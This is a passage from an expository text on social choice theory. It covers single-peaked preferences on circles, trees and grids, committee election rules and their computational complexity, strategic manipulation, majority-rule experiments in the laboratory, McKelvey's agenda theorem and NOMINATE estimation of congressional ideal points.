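| at 5 o'clock | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| at 9 o'clock | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Site 12 beats site 4, site 4 beats site 8, and site 8 beats site 12, each by two votes to one.

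Peters and Lackner adapted McGarvey's construction to prove that every possible majority pattern can arise when preferences are single-peaked on a circle. Suppose five sites lie around the circle in the order a, b, c, d, e, and we want a to beat c. We add one voter who ranks the sites bacde and another who ranks them edacb. In both rankings, the k best sites always form an unbroken stretch of the circle. As in McGarvey's construction, the two voters agree only that a is better than c, so their votes cancel on every other pair.

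Preferences on a circle also lack the protection against misreporting. As with unrestricted preferences, the only strategyproof rules under which every option can win are dictatorships. Peters and Lackner show that Moulin's no-show paradox also occurs on a circle. With four or more options, any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists will sometimes give a voter a worse result than if she had stayed at home.

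Preferences over sites on a straight road can be single-peaked on a circle. Suppose a town needs a recycling depot somewhere along the road. Residents who want it close by for convenience have single-peaked preferences, and those who want it far away because of the lorries have single-caved ones. Both kinds of ranking are single-peaked on the circle formed by joining the road's ends. If a resident wants the depot far away, her worst sites form an unbroken stretch around her home, so the remaining sites, which are her best, form an unbroken stretch of the circle that runs across the join.

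One resident who disagrees with the others in this way is enough to create a cycle, like the member of the interest rate committee who thought a half measure worse than either extreme. Peters and Lackner report that the only strategyproof rules in this case are again dictatorships, though other strategyproof rules exist if everyone already knows each resident's best or worst point, because residents then have less to lie about.

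### Choosing several sites

Suppose the town can afford k libraries, and each resident will use the one she ranks highest. In 1983 Chamberlin and Courant proposed a rule for electing representative committees, and it fits this case. Each voter gives a committee the Borda score of her favourite member, meaning the number of options she ranks below that member. The rule elects the committee with the highest total. A later, egalitarian version maximises the score of the worst-off voter.

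Checking every set of sites soon becomes impractical, since there are about 10 billion ways to place 10 libraries on 50 sites. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every large input. The difficulty already appears under a simpler scoring system, in which a voter gives one point if either of her two best options is chosen and none otherwise. Posting guards at k street corners so that every street has a guard on at least one end is a well-known NP-hard problem. If we create one voter for each street, whose two best options are the corners at its ends, then a committee of k corners that satisfies every voter is also a solution for the guards. A fast method for electing committees would therefore solve the guard problem quickly too. Lu and Boutilier proved in 2011 that the rule is also NP-hard with Borda scores.

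Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2013) showed that when preferences are single-peaked on a line, one can build the best committee by working from one end to the other. Suppose sites a to e lie along a road from west to east, and eleven residents rank them as follows. The last five columns give the Borda scores.

| Residents | Ranking | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | abcde | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
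| 3 | bcade | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | cbdae | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | dceba | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | edcba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

For each site and each number of libraries, the algorithm records the best total among sets in which that site is the easternmost.

| Easternmost library | One library | Two libraries | Three libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 16 | – | – |
| b | 28 | 30 (ab) | – |
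| c | 30 | 35 (bc) | 37 (abc) |
| d | 22 | 37 (bd) | 39 (abd or bcd) |
| e | 14 | 38 (be) | 41 (bce) |

To fill in the last entry, we add e to the best pair that ends at b, c or d.

- The best pair ending at b is ab, with 30 points. The resident who likes d best gains one point by switching from b to e, and the three who like e best gain three points each, so the total is 40.
- The best pair ending at c is bc, with 35 points. Three residents gain two points each by switching from c to e, so the total is 41.
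- The best pair ending at d is bd, with 37 points. Three residents gain one point each by switching from d to e, so the total is 40.

The shortcut works because only residents who would use the easternmost existing library switch to a new one further east. If someone who uses a library further west preferred the new one, she would rank the easternmost existing library below both, although it lies between them. Single-peaked preferences rule this out. The gain from the new library therefore depends only on its site and the site of the easternmost existing library, not on where the others are. With 50 sites and 10 libraries, the shortcut takes about 11,000 comparisons instead of 10 billion.

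In this example, the best single site is c, which is also the Condorcet winner. The best pair is b and e, and the best three are b, c and e, so the best pair leaves out c even though the best three include it. A town that adds libraries in stages may therefore be unable to have the best set at every stage.

The egalitarian version chooses b and d instead, because they give every resident her first or second choice. With b and e, one resident gets only her third. To find such a set, we mark each resident's two best sites, which are neighbours on the road. We then move east and build a library only when we reach the last marked site of a resident who doesn't yet have a library at one of hers. If this takes more libraries than are available, we mark each resident's three best sites and repeat, and so on.

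### Where the shortcut survives

Peters, Yu and colleagues (2020) show in *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Tree* that the egalitarian version stays easy to solve on a tree. We start at a site at the end of a road. If some resident accepts only that site, we build there. Otherwise, everyone who accepts it also accepts its neighbour, so we cross it off and continue inwards.

Maximising the total is NP-hard on trees, even with Borda scores and no two sites more than four steps apart. Peters and colleagues found fast algorithms for trees with few dead ends, such as a town with one long main road and a couple of branches. For Borda scores, they also found fast algorithms for trees where all but a few sites are dead ends, such as a star.

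The method for the line starts at one end, so it doesn't work on a circle. Peters and Lackner instead allow fractions of a library at each site and look for the best combination of fractions, which a computer can find quickly. In general, the best combination may consist of fractions such as halves and thirds, which can't be built. But if preferences are single-peaked on a circle, one of the best combinations always consists of whole libraries. The best committee can therefore be found quickly on a circle, even though a Condorcet winner isn't guaranteed. A tree does guarantee a Condorcet winner, but the best committee can be hard to find.

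Single-crossing preferences also make the rule easy to compute. If we line up the voters in single-crossing order, the users of each library form an unbroken stretch of the line. Otherwise two voters would use library a while somebody between them used b, and the preference between a and b would switch twice, which single-crossing rules out. An algorithm can therefore work from one end and divide the line into k stretches. A similar method works if the voters form a tree instead of a line.

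The simpler scoring system can stay NP-hard even when cycles are ruled out. The caterpillar domain from the previous section rules out cycles, but any two options can occupy the top two places, so the argument about guards at street corners still applies.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule also does not account for capacity, so one library might serve half the town while another has a handful of users. In 1995 Monroe proposed a variant in which each committee member represents about the same number of voters. With Borda scores, this variant is NP-hard to compute even for single-crossing preferences. Elkind and colleagues listed the single-peaked case as open in 2022.

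### Other voting rules that become easy

Several rules for choosing a single winner are NP-hard for similar reasons. Each elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise looks for the option or ranking that comes closest in some sense:

- Dodgson's rule (1876), from the author better known as Lewis Carroll, counts the swaps of neighbouring options in voters' rankings that would make an option the Condorcet winner. The option that needs fewest wins.
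- Young's rule (1977) counts the voters who would have to be removed.
- Kemeny's rule (1959) looks for the ranking that agrees with the voters on as many pairwise comparisons as possible, and elects the option at the top.

If the number of voters is odd and preferences are single-crossing, or single-peaked on a line or a tree, there is a Condorcet winner. Kemeny's, Young's and Dodgson's rules all elect it, and finding it takes only a count of pairwise votes. With an even number of voters, Kemeny's and Young's rules elect all the options that lose to no other. Dodgson's rule does not always do so, but fast methods exist for finding its winners when preferences are single-peaked or single-crossing.

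The full Kemeny ranking is harder to find than the Kemeny winner. On a line, or with single-crossing preferences, the Kemeny ranking is the majority ranking if the number of voters is odd. On a tree, finding it is NP-hard, because adding a new option that every voter ranks first makes any profile single-peaked on a star, with the new option at the centre. The order of the remaining options is then as hard to find as before. On a circle, Kemeny's rule is also NP-hard, because any majority pattern can occur, but Peters and Lackner found a fast algorithm for Young's rule.

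### When manipulation becomes easy

Every non-trivial rule for three or more options can be manipulated, but some researchers hoped that computing a successful manipulation would be too hard in practice. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) showed that many of these computational barriers disappear when preferences are single-peaked.

Suppose representatives of several districts, with different numbers of votes, are choosing among three sites. Each votes against her last choice, and the site with the fewest votes against it wins. A coalition that wants c to win may need to split its votes equally between voting against a and voting against b. Deciding whether a long list of large numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard. But if b lies between a and c on a shared axis, nobody can plausibly rank b last. The coalition can then usefully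 vote only against a, so it doesn't need to work out how to split its votes.

This argument assumes that the coalition's false rankings must also be single-peaked. A few voters whose preferences are not single-peaked can make manipulation NP-hard again. Elkind and colleagues report that with m options, this rule stays easy to manipulate if removing at most m − 3 voters would make the profile single-peaked, and is NP-hard to manipulate if more must be removed. With three options, one exception is therefore enough. More options do not always make manipulation harder. If each voter instead votes against three options, and preferences are single-peaked, manipulation is easy with four options, NP-hard with five and easy again with six or more.

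Single-peaked preferences also make it easier to compute how an organiser could influence the result by adding or removing voters or candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues found fast algorithms for many such problems that are NP-hard in general. But removing voters to change a Borda election is still NP-hard when preferences are single-peaked, and so is manipulation of the single transferable vote by a coalition whose votes carry unequal weight.

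A referee asked why a single-peaked electorate would not simply use the median rule, which gives nobody a reason to lie. Faliszewski and colleagues answered that an electorate usually cannot change its rule when it discovers that preferences are single-peaked, and that a strategyproof rule does not stop an organiser from adding or removing voters. Losing the protection of NP-hardness may still matter less than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and manipulators often have methods that work on typical ones.

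### Electing several options with simpler ballots

Instead of Chamberlin and Courant's method, many towns would use the simpler bloc voting, in which each resident votes for as many sites as there are libraries to build. Calver, Pallan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* that if at least half of the options win, the winners are neighbours on the axis and each beats every loser in a pairwise vote.

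With fewer winners, the centre can lose out. In one of their examples, 61 voters choose two of five options.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20 | bacde |
| 10 | cbade |
| 11 | cdeba |
| 20 | decba |

Options b and d win with 30 and 31 votes, and c gets only 21, although c would beat either of them by 41 votes to 20. Whether leaving out c is a fault depends on the purpose of the vote. If the town is making a shortlist for one library, the shortlist should include c. If it is building two libraries, the Chamberlin–Courant rule also selects b and d, with a total score of 223 against 204 for the next best pairs.

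Calver and colleagues also simulated elections with 10,001 voters to see how often bloc voting chooses the top options in the majority ranking. With five options and two winners, it did so 99% of the time when all single-peaked profiles were equally likely, 63% when voters' positions on a line followed a bell curve, and 28% when they formed two opposing camps. The 99% figure is probably a poor guide to real elections, because treating all profiles as equally likely makes extreme options very unpopular.

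Another approach is to check whether each group of residents gets its fair share of libraries. Suppose each resident approves of some sites and wants as many of them as possible to have libraries. If there are ten libraries, 30% of the residents can claim three. A committee, here the set of chosen sites, is core-stable if no group could use its share to give every member more libraries she approves of than the committee does. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (2025) cites a 2022 proof by Pierczyński and Skowron that such a committee always exists if each voter approves of an unbroken stretch of a shared axis.

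For unrestricted approvals, the same paper proves that a core committee exists for up to eight seats. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026) extends this to any number of seats if the voters have at most seven different approval sets. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) settles the question for up to eight equally weighted voters, but the general question was still open in September 2026.

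A lottery can treat groups more evenly than any fixed choice of sites. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections*, Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2026) look for lotteries that are fair on average and produce a reasonable committee (here, a set of sites) in every draw. Suppose five sites along a road, a to e, should each have a 40% chance of getting one of two libraries. We divide a line of length 2 into five equal segments, one for each site, in the same order as on the road. We pick a random point in the first half of the line and a second point 1 further on, and build on the two sites whose segments contain them. The result is ac, ad, bd, be or ce, each with probability one fifth, so the libraries are never on neighbouring sites. In general, every stretch of road gets its expected number of libraries, rounded up or down. Avramidis and colleagues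 proved that this is the only way of drawing committees with that property.

If each resident approves an unbroken stretch of sites, this method turns any core-stable set of probabilities into committees that are all core-stable. Each resident gets at least her expected number of approved libraries, rounded down. A group can object to a committee only if every member would gain at least one more approved library, which would put her above her expected number. The group would then have objected to the probabilities too.

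The two aims conflict when residents like some sites more than others and add up the benefits of all the libraries. Even with single-peaked preferences, no rule can both make the lottery core-stable and guarantee "justified representation" in every draw. Under this weak requirement, if k libraries are built and at least one kth of the residents all value the same site at a given level or more, at least one of those residents must get at least that much total benefit from the chosen libraries.

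Avramidis and colleagues use two factors to show how far the first aim must be relaxed. An objecting group's members must improve their expected benefit by a factor of α for the objection to count, and the group's claim to seats is reduced by a factor of β. Justified representation in every draw is possible for all single-peaked preferences if αβ is at least 2, and impossible for some if it is less. It is therefore enough either to count only objections that would more than double each member's benefit or to halve the number of seats a group can claim.

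## Laboratory committees: majority rule in two dimensions

The library sites in the previous section lay along roads, but some groups can choose any point on a plane. In theory, there is then almost never a Condorcet winner, yet committees in the laboratory usually settle on similar compromises. Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott observed these compromises in experiments with 65 five-person committees, which they reported in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978).

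Each committee had to choose a point on a grid on a blackboard. The coordinates had no meaning, but each member had an ideal point and earned less money the further the outcome was from it. Members could not tell each other how much they stood to earn. Everyone would earn little if the committee stayed at the starting point. Any member could propose another point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it, and the session ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

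The core is the set of options that no majority would replace with another. In 50 of the committees, Fiorina and Plott arranged the ideal points so that the core was a single point, which was also the Condorcet winner. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, reports that only ten of these committees chose exactly that point, but the others tended to choose points near it. In one series the core was at (61, 69) and the average outcome was (60, 72). Outcomes were less scattered when more money was at stake.

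For the other 15 committees, Fiorina and Plott moved one member's ideal point slightly, so that every point lost to some other point. The outcomes still clustered, with less than half the variance of outcomes in the low-stakes committees that had a core. Fiorina and Plott compared 16 theories. The core predicted best when there was one, but none of the theories accounted well for the committees without one.

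### Plott's symmetry condition

Voters have Euclidean preferences if each ranks points by their distance from her ideal point. In 1967 Plott showed when an odd number of such voters have a Condorcet winner. If no two ideal points coincide, there is a winner only if one ideal point lies at the centre and the others form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it.

In the largest series of experiments, member A's ideal point was at (39, 68). This point lies on the straight line between C at (25, 72) and E at (165, 32) and, apart from rounding, on the line between B at (30, 52) and D at (62, 109). Since C and E lie in opposite directions from A, no move away from A can bring the outcome closer to both of them. The same is true of B and D. A proposal to leave A's ideal point therefore gets at most one vote from each pair and none from A, so it loses by at least three votes to two.

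Moving one member's ideal point a short distance breaks this symmetry. In the committees without a core, A's ideal point was at (51, 59), 15 units from (39, 68), and the other four were the same. That leaves (39, 68) losing to (41, 68), which is closer to A, D and E.

Plott's condition also does not rule out cycles if voters disagree about how much each dimension matters. Potthoff (2022), in *Radial Symmetry Does Not Preclude Condorcet Cycles*, gives an example with voters spread evenly over a square that runs from −10 to 10 in both dimensions. At every point, half the voters care only about the first dimension and half only about the second. The options are a at (1, 7), b at (3, −7) and c at (−9, 5). Of the voters who care about the first dimension, 60% prefer a to b, and the others split evenly, so a wins by 55% to 45%. b beats c and c beats a by the same margin. If every voter weighted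 the two dimensions equally, majority rule would rank a first, b second and c third.

### From any point to any other

Three voters at the corners of a triangle cannot satisfy Plott's condition. Suppose three villages, P, Q and R, are choosing a site for a shared clinic, and each wants the straight-line distance to it to be as short as possible. P is at (0, 0), Q at (10, 0) and R at (0, 10), measured in kilometres east and north.

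Every site loses to some other site. A straight line runs through each pair of the three villages, and no site is on all three lines. Moving the current site at a right angle onto a line it is not on brings it closer to every point on that line, including the two villages, so the new site wins with their two votes.

Someone who chooses the order of proposals can lead the villages to a site that they all consider worse than the one they started with.

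| Proposed site | Km from P | Km from Q | Km from R | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), the start | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | – |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Q and R |
| (6, −5) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | P and Q |
| (14, 3) | 14.3 | 5.0 | 15.7 | Q and R |
| (−13, 3) | 13.3 | 23.2 | 14.8 | P and R |
| (3, 3) again | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | all three |

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if voters have Euclidean preferences and there is no Condorcet winner, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. In 1979 he extended the theorem to a much wider class of preferences.

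Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, explains the theorem using median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. The smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line is called the yolk. If there is a Condorcet winner, all the median lines pass through it and the yolk shrinks to that point. Otherwise, every point loses to some point further from the yolk's centre. An agenda setter can therefore lead the committee outwards, vote by vote, until the current point is so remote that her intended destination beats it.

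No single vote can move the outcome outwards by more than the yolk's diameter. For the villages, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle, with a diameter of 5.9 km, so a few votes can move the outcome a long way. If the yolk is small, moving the outcome that far takes many votes, with proposals jumping back and forth across the plane. In simulations with several hundred voters scattered at random, the yolk's radius is about a quarter of that typical of small groups. But the yolk can stay large when voters form two opposing camps. In Miller's example with camps of 218 and 217, it lies against the inner edge of the larger camp and would move to the other side if one voter changed camps.

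Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem is often confused with McKelvey's, but it concerns sequences of small steps and does not require voters to rank points by distance. P and Q both gain as the clinic approaches the line between them, but only until it gets there. In the table, the second vote jumps across that line. If each proposal may differ only slightly from the last, the site stays in or near the triangle. In three or more dimensions, as Schofield and others later showed, even small steps can generally lead almost anywhere when the number of voters is odd. The risk of small steps leading far away therefore depends on how many dimensions real votes have, and one or two seem to be enough to describe votes in the US Congress.

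### Kramer's argument and the division of a sum

Value restriction and similar conditions are of little help when the options are points on a plane. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, pointed out that economists had formulated these conditions for lists of separate options, although many economic choices involve several quantities that vary continuously. He showed that the conditions fail if, at even one point, three voters want to move in directions such that no two are parallel and none lies between the other two.

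The villages want to move in three such directions from (3, 3). If site a is at (2, 2), b at (4, 2) and c at (3, 4), then P ranks them abc, Q bca and R cab, which are Condorcet's rankings. They violate value restriction, and also limited agreement and extremal restriction, the two alternatives that Sen and Pattanaik identified. Making the options more alike does not remove the cycle, because the rankings stay the same if the three sites move proportionally closer to (3, 3), even to within a few metres of it. In a large electorate on a plane, it would be surprising if no three voters disagreed in this way.

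Majority rule fails most plainly when people divide a sum of money. We have seen three selfish people whose rankings of three ways to share a pie form a majority cycle. In fact, every possible division loses to some other division, because somebody always receives something and the other two can vote to split her share between them. Dividing $100 among three people is a two-dimensional choice, since the first two shares determine the third. An equal division loses to one of $50, $50 and nothing. That loses to $99 for the first person, nothing for the second and $1 for the third, so two votes are enough to give one person almost everything.

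### Why the laboratory committees settled

One explanation of the clustering is that sensible committee members ignore most of the points that could win a vote. Option x covers option y if x beats y and also beats everything that y beats. Anyone who proposes y risks losing to x, and y has no advantage over x against any other option. The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only uncovered option. Otherwise, each uncovered option beats every other option either directly or in two steps, by beating a third option that beats the other one.

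Nicholas Miller introduced the uncovered set in 1980, and McKelvey proved in 1986 that it lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. Site (−13, 3) is too far out to belong to the uncovered set, because (3, 3) covers that site. Majority votes can lead there, but villages that think ahead should not end up there.

For years nobody could locate the uncovered set precisely except in simple cases. Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006), in *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*, estimated it for the classic experiments by using a computer to check points on a grid. Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017) report in *The uncovered set and its applications* that 12 of Fiorina and Plott's 15 committees without a core chose a point inside the uncovered set, and one just missed it. Grofman and Godfrey (2014), in *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making*, give the share inside as 90% across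 nearly a dozen experiments.

Bianco and his co-workers also ran 103 new sessions, with four arrangements of ideal points.

| Arrangement | Sessions | Inside the uncovered set | Inside or just outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, first | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Five people, second | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 people, first | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 people, second | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence because the uncovered set took up 64% of the Pareto set, the points where no member can be made better off without making another worse off. In the second arrangement it took up only 18%, so 17 hits out of 28 are stronger evidence. Most of the large groups ended outside it, though often not far outside. Palfrey makes a similar objection to the reanalysis of the older experiments, where the uncovered set was often too large to give a precise prediction.

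A rival theory predicts that outcomes will cluster around the "strong point", the point that loses to the fewest other points. Grofman and Godfrey report that it explains the classic experiments about as well as the uncovered set does. The two predictions are hard to separate because the strong point is itself in the uncovered set. Bianco and colleagues describe a later test that divided the plane into quarters around the strong point. Outcomes were more common in quarters that contained more of the uncovered set, which favours the uncovered set over a simple pull towards the strong point. Neither theory describes how a committee reaches an outcome. Grofman and Godfrey simulated members who at first accept only their own ideal points and gradually lower their demands, but the simulations predicted outcomes less well than the strong point did.

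*Stopping rules for majority voting* (Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues, 2018) repeated two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements with 49 groups of five, whose members could earn up to $18 plus $5 for turning up. Groups that could vote to adjourn ended on average 7.7 units from the core when there was one, and 16.1 units from the same point when there wasn't. The second average falls to about 9.7 without one group that agreed at once on a distant point its members considered fair. Of all 24 groups without a core, 15 ended in the uncovered set.

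Fairness can also draw committees away from a core. Palfrey describes an experiment by Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller in which three-person committees chose from a short list where the fair option was not the core, and eight of the ten picked the fair option. Another possible reason is that people may not bother to vote for a small gain. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), Jan Sauermann had committees with fixed preferences make repeated decisions, and the outcomes moved away from the core over time. Whether there was a core made no noticeable difference. The stability of these committees is therefore well established, but the core cannot fully explain it, even where a core exists.

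### Stability from procedure

In 1979 Kenneth Shepsle offered a different answer to McKelvey. Legislatures restrict who may propose what, and when, and these rules can create stable outcomes that majority rule alone would not, which he called structure-induced equilibria. Suppose the villages may change only one coordinate of the clinic's site at a time. Preferences are single-peaked along any straight line, so Black's theorem applies to each vote. The villages' median position is 0 on both the west-east and south-north axes, so the clinic goes to (0, 0), which is village P. Q and R would both prefer (1, 1), but nobody may propose a move in two directions at once.

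The result depends on how the location is split into dimensions. If the villages instead vote first on how far north-east the clinic should be and then on how far south-east, the median positions place it at (5, 5), halfway between Q and R. Dividing a bill into separate questions may therefore give someone as much influence as setting the order of the votes.

De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso show in *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* that when voters choose two policies at once, there is generally no Condorcet winner, even if the voters differ in only one respect, such as income. Voting separately on each dimension may therefore still be useful in this case.

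Small changes in procedure can matter in the laboratory too. Fiorina and Plott noted that if they had stopped each session once a proposal had beaten five others, 17 of the 40 committees in their largest series would have had a different result. In some of Dougherty and colleagues' groups, only member E, whose ideal point was the furthest from the core, could end the session. Outcomes in these groups averaged 80 units from her ideal point, compared with about 133 under the other rules. One group went through 98 rounds, but holding out for longer did not help E.

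In other groups, voting stopped after 15 minutes. A strategic first proposer would wait until the last moment and then propose her own ideal point, since a majority would prefer it to the poor starting point. Someone tried this in only one of 17 groups. Three of the other four members voted the proposal down, even though this left them worse off, and one called the idea of letting the proposer win "utterly repulsive". Such reactions may limit an agenda setter's power more than McKelvey's theorem suggests.

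### Requiring more than a simple majority

A group can also prevent cycles by making it harder to replace the current option. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that if options vary along d dimensions and replacing one takes more than d/(d + 1) of the votes, some option is always unbeatable. In two dimensions, this means more than two thirds of the votes. The worst case is an electorate split equally among three ideal points at the corners of a triangle. The requirement approaches unanimity as the number of dimensions grows.

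Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed that a much smaller majority is enough if voters are not clustered like this. In the simplest version, voters have Euclidean preferences and their ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region, one without dents or holes. No rival to the average of these ideal points can then win more than

1 − (d/(d + 1))^d

of the votes. For one dimension this is 1/2, as in Black's theorem, since the average and the median of an even spread are the same. For two dimensions it is 5/9, or about 56%, and for three about 58%. As d grows, it rises towards 1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718. That limit is just over 63%, so a 64% rule is enough for any number of dimensions.

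To see where 5/9 comes from, suppose the voters are spread evenly over a triangle. Any rival's supporters lie on one side of a straight line, and the average point lies on the other. The rival does best when this line runs almost through the average point, parallel to one side of the triangle. The line then cuts off a smaller triangle with two thirds of the original height and width, and so 4/9 of the area, which leaves the rival at most 5/9 of the votes.

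In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) extended the 64% result to a wider class of preferences and to uneven spreads of voters. Their conditions allow, for example, a bell curve, but not two separate camps with few voters between them. Under a 64% rule, the average voter's favourite cannot lose once the group has adopted it, but it may never get enough votes to replace a bad status quo.

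### Single-peaked preferences on a grid

All these results rely on distances or other details of the space. We can try to define two-dimensional single-peakedness from rankings alone, as we did on a line. We place the options on a plane and require each voter to prefer y to z whenever y lies between her favourite and z in both dimensions. If we may choose the arrangement after seeing the rankings, this rules out very little. For example, if four options are at (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 1) and (4, 3), none of them lies between two others in both dimensions, so all 24 rankings are allowed. Elkind and colleagues prove that with d dimensions, every profile with up to 2^(2^(d−1)) options satisfies the requirement under some arrangement. This limit is four options for two dimensions and 16 for three.

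In 1993 Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti instead fixed the arrangement in advance as a complete grid, with an option for every combination of positions. Suppose a town must decide whether to build a pool and whether to build a library. A resident whose favourite is "neither" must now rank "both" last, because "pool only" and "library only" lie between them. The grid allows eight of the 24 possible rankings of the four options.

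A majority cycle is still possible. Suppose three residents have the following preferences, from best to worst:

- Resident 1: neither, pool only, library only, both.
- Resident 2: pool only, both, neither, library only.
- Resident 3: library only, both, neither, pool only.

"Neither" beats "pool only", which beats "both", which beats "neither". "Library only" loses to "neither", so there is no Condorcet winner.

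The grid does provide a strategyproof rule. The town can take the median of the residents' favourites in each dimension, which here means a separate majority vote on each building. As on a line, a resident who misreports her favourite can only push the result further from it, in one or both dimensions. The honest result then lies between her favourite and the new result, so she prefers the honest result. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti proved that if every option must be able to win, the only strategyproof rules are those that decide each dimension separately, using medians or variants of them, such as Moulin's rules with phantom votes.

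In the example, each building loses two votes to one, although residents 2 and 3 would rather have both than neither. They could get both by agreeing to vote for each other's project, but neither can gain by changing only her own vote.

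## Roll-call votes in the US Congress: estimating a hidden line

In the laboratory, the experimenter gives each committee member an ideal point. Political scientists can't directly observe the ideal points of members of the US Congress, so they infer them from votes. This work builds on a method that the American psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950 for turning people's rankings into positions on a line.

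### Unfolding rankings

Suppose four options lie on a line, with a at 0, b at 2, c at 3 and d at 7, and voters have Euclidean preferences. A voter prefers a to b exactly when her ideal point is to the left of 1, the midpoint between a and b. The four options form six pairs, and the six midpoints divide the line into seven stretches. Voters whose ideal points lie in the same stretch rank the options the same way.

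| Ideal point | Ranking | Midpoint at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | abcd | a and b |
| 1 to 1.5 | bacd | a and c |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | bcad | b and c |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | cbad | a and d |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | cbda | b and d |
| 4.5 to 5 | cdba | c and d |
| above 5 | dcba | – |

The other 17 of the 24 possible rankings cannot occur. Coombs called his method unfolding because folding the line at a voter's ideal point puts the options in the order of her ranking, and the researcher has to unfold many such rankings into one line.

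The rankings even contain some information about distances. Of the eight single-peaked rankings on this axis, only bcda is missing. A voter with that ranking would have to be to the right of the midpoint of a and d and to the left of the midpoint of b and c, which is impossible here because the midpoint of b and c is further left. So if somebody in a group ranks the options cbad, the gap between a and b must be smaller than the gap between c and d, and if somebody ranks them bcda, it must be larger.

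Euclidean preferences on a line are always both single-peaked and single-crossing. A voter's k nearest options form an unbroken stretch, and each pair of options divides the voters at a single midpoint. The reverse is not true. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three voters and six options, a to f, in which the preferences have both properties but no positions on a line can produce them:

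- Voter 1 prefers e to a and b to c, so the midpoint of a and e must be to the left of the midpoint of b and c.
- Voter 2 prefers d to c and a to f, so the midpoint of c and d must be to the left of the midpoint of a and f.
- Voter 3 prefers f to b and d to e, so the midpoint of b and f must be to the left of the midpoint of d and e.

If we add the three inequalities, each side contains all six positions once, so the total would have to be smaller than itself.

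### From yes-or-no votes to positions

In a roll-call vote, the record shows how each member voted. This is much less information than a ranking, since it covers one pair of outcomes, and the researcher doesn't know where on the line those outcomes lie. In the 1980s the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed a program called NOMINATE to estimate all the positions together. In one dimension, the model that Everson, Valelly and colleagues (2016) explain in *NOMINATE and American Political Development* works as follows:

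1. Each member has an ideal point, x.
2. Each vote has two outcomes, one at position y if the motion passes and one at position n if it fails.
3. A member gets utility β exp(−d²/2) from an outcome at distance d from her ideal point. This is a bell curve with its top at the ideal point, and a larger β means that policy matters more relative to chance.
4. Random error then affects her choice, so she votes yea with probability Φ(utility of y − utility of n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
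5. At the midpoint of y and n the probability is one half. This is the cut point. On a plane it becomes a cutting line, with likely yeas on one side and likely nays on the other.

The program searches for the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. It adjusts the outcomes while holding the ideal points fixed, then the ideal points while holding the outcomes fixed, then β, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. It leaves out votes in which the minority was smaller than 2.5%. The votes alone don't determine which end of the line is the left, so the researcher has to choose.

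Suppose β is 5, the yea outcome is at 0.3 and the nay outcome at 0.7. A member at 0.5 is equally likely to vote either way. A member at 0 votes yea with probability 81%, and one at −0.5 with probability 88%. But at −1 the probability falls to 83%, because both outcomes are so far away that the difference between them matters less to her.

This does not happen in the main Bayesian alternative, which Joshua Clinton, Simon Jackman and Douglas Rivers published in 2004. In their model, a member loses the square of her distance from the outcome, so her gain from a yea outcome is

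(x − n)² − (x − y)² = 2(y − n)(x − (y + n)/2).

The cut point is still the midpoint, but the gain now grows steadily with a member's distance from it, so the most extreme members are the most predictable. The Bayesian method also starts with a probability distribution for every unknown and updates it using the votes, which gives each member a range of plausible positions as well as a best estimate. Everson and colleagues note that scores from the rival methods correlate closely.

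### How well one dimension fits

The simplest measure of fit is the share of individual votes that fall on the predicted side of the cut point. But if a motion passes by 60 votes to 40, we could get 60% right by assuming that everyone voted with the majority. Researchers therefore also report the share of that rule's errors that the model removes. A model that makes eight errors on this vote instead of 40 removes 80% of them.

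Poole and Rosenthal found that a one-dimensional model correctly classified about 83% of votes in the history of Congress. A second dimension raised this to 85%, and a third added almost nothing. Voteview, the website that publishes the scores, reports that a later two-dimensional version correctly classifies 87% of about 17 million individual votes, with 62% fewer errors than predicting that every member votes with the majority on each roll call.

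The second dimension has mattered most when an issue divided the parties internally. Voteview's *About the project* lists slavery, currency, nativism and civil rights among such issues. In the 1930s, many Southern Democrats supported liberal economic policies but opposed laws against lynching. John Rankin of Mississippi was on the liberal side of the first dimension and had the most conservative score possible on the second.

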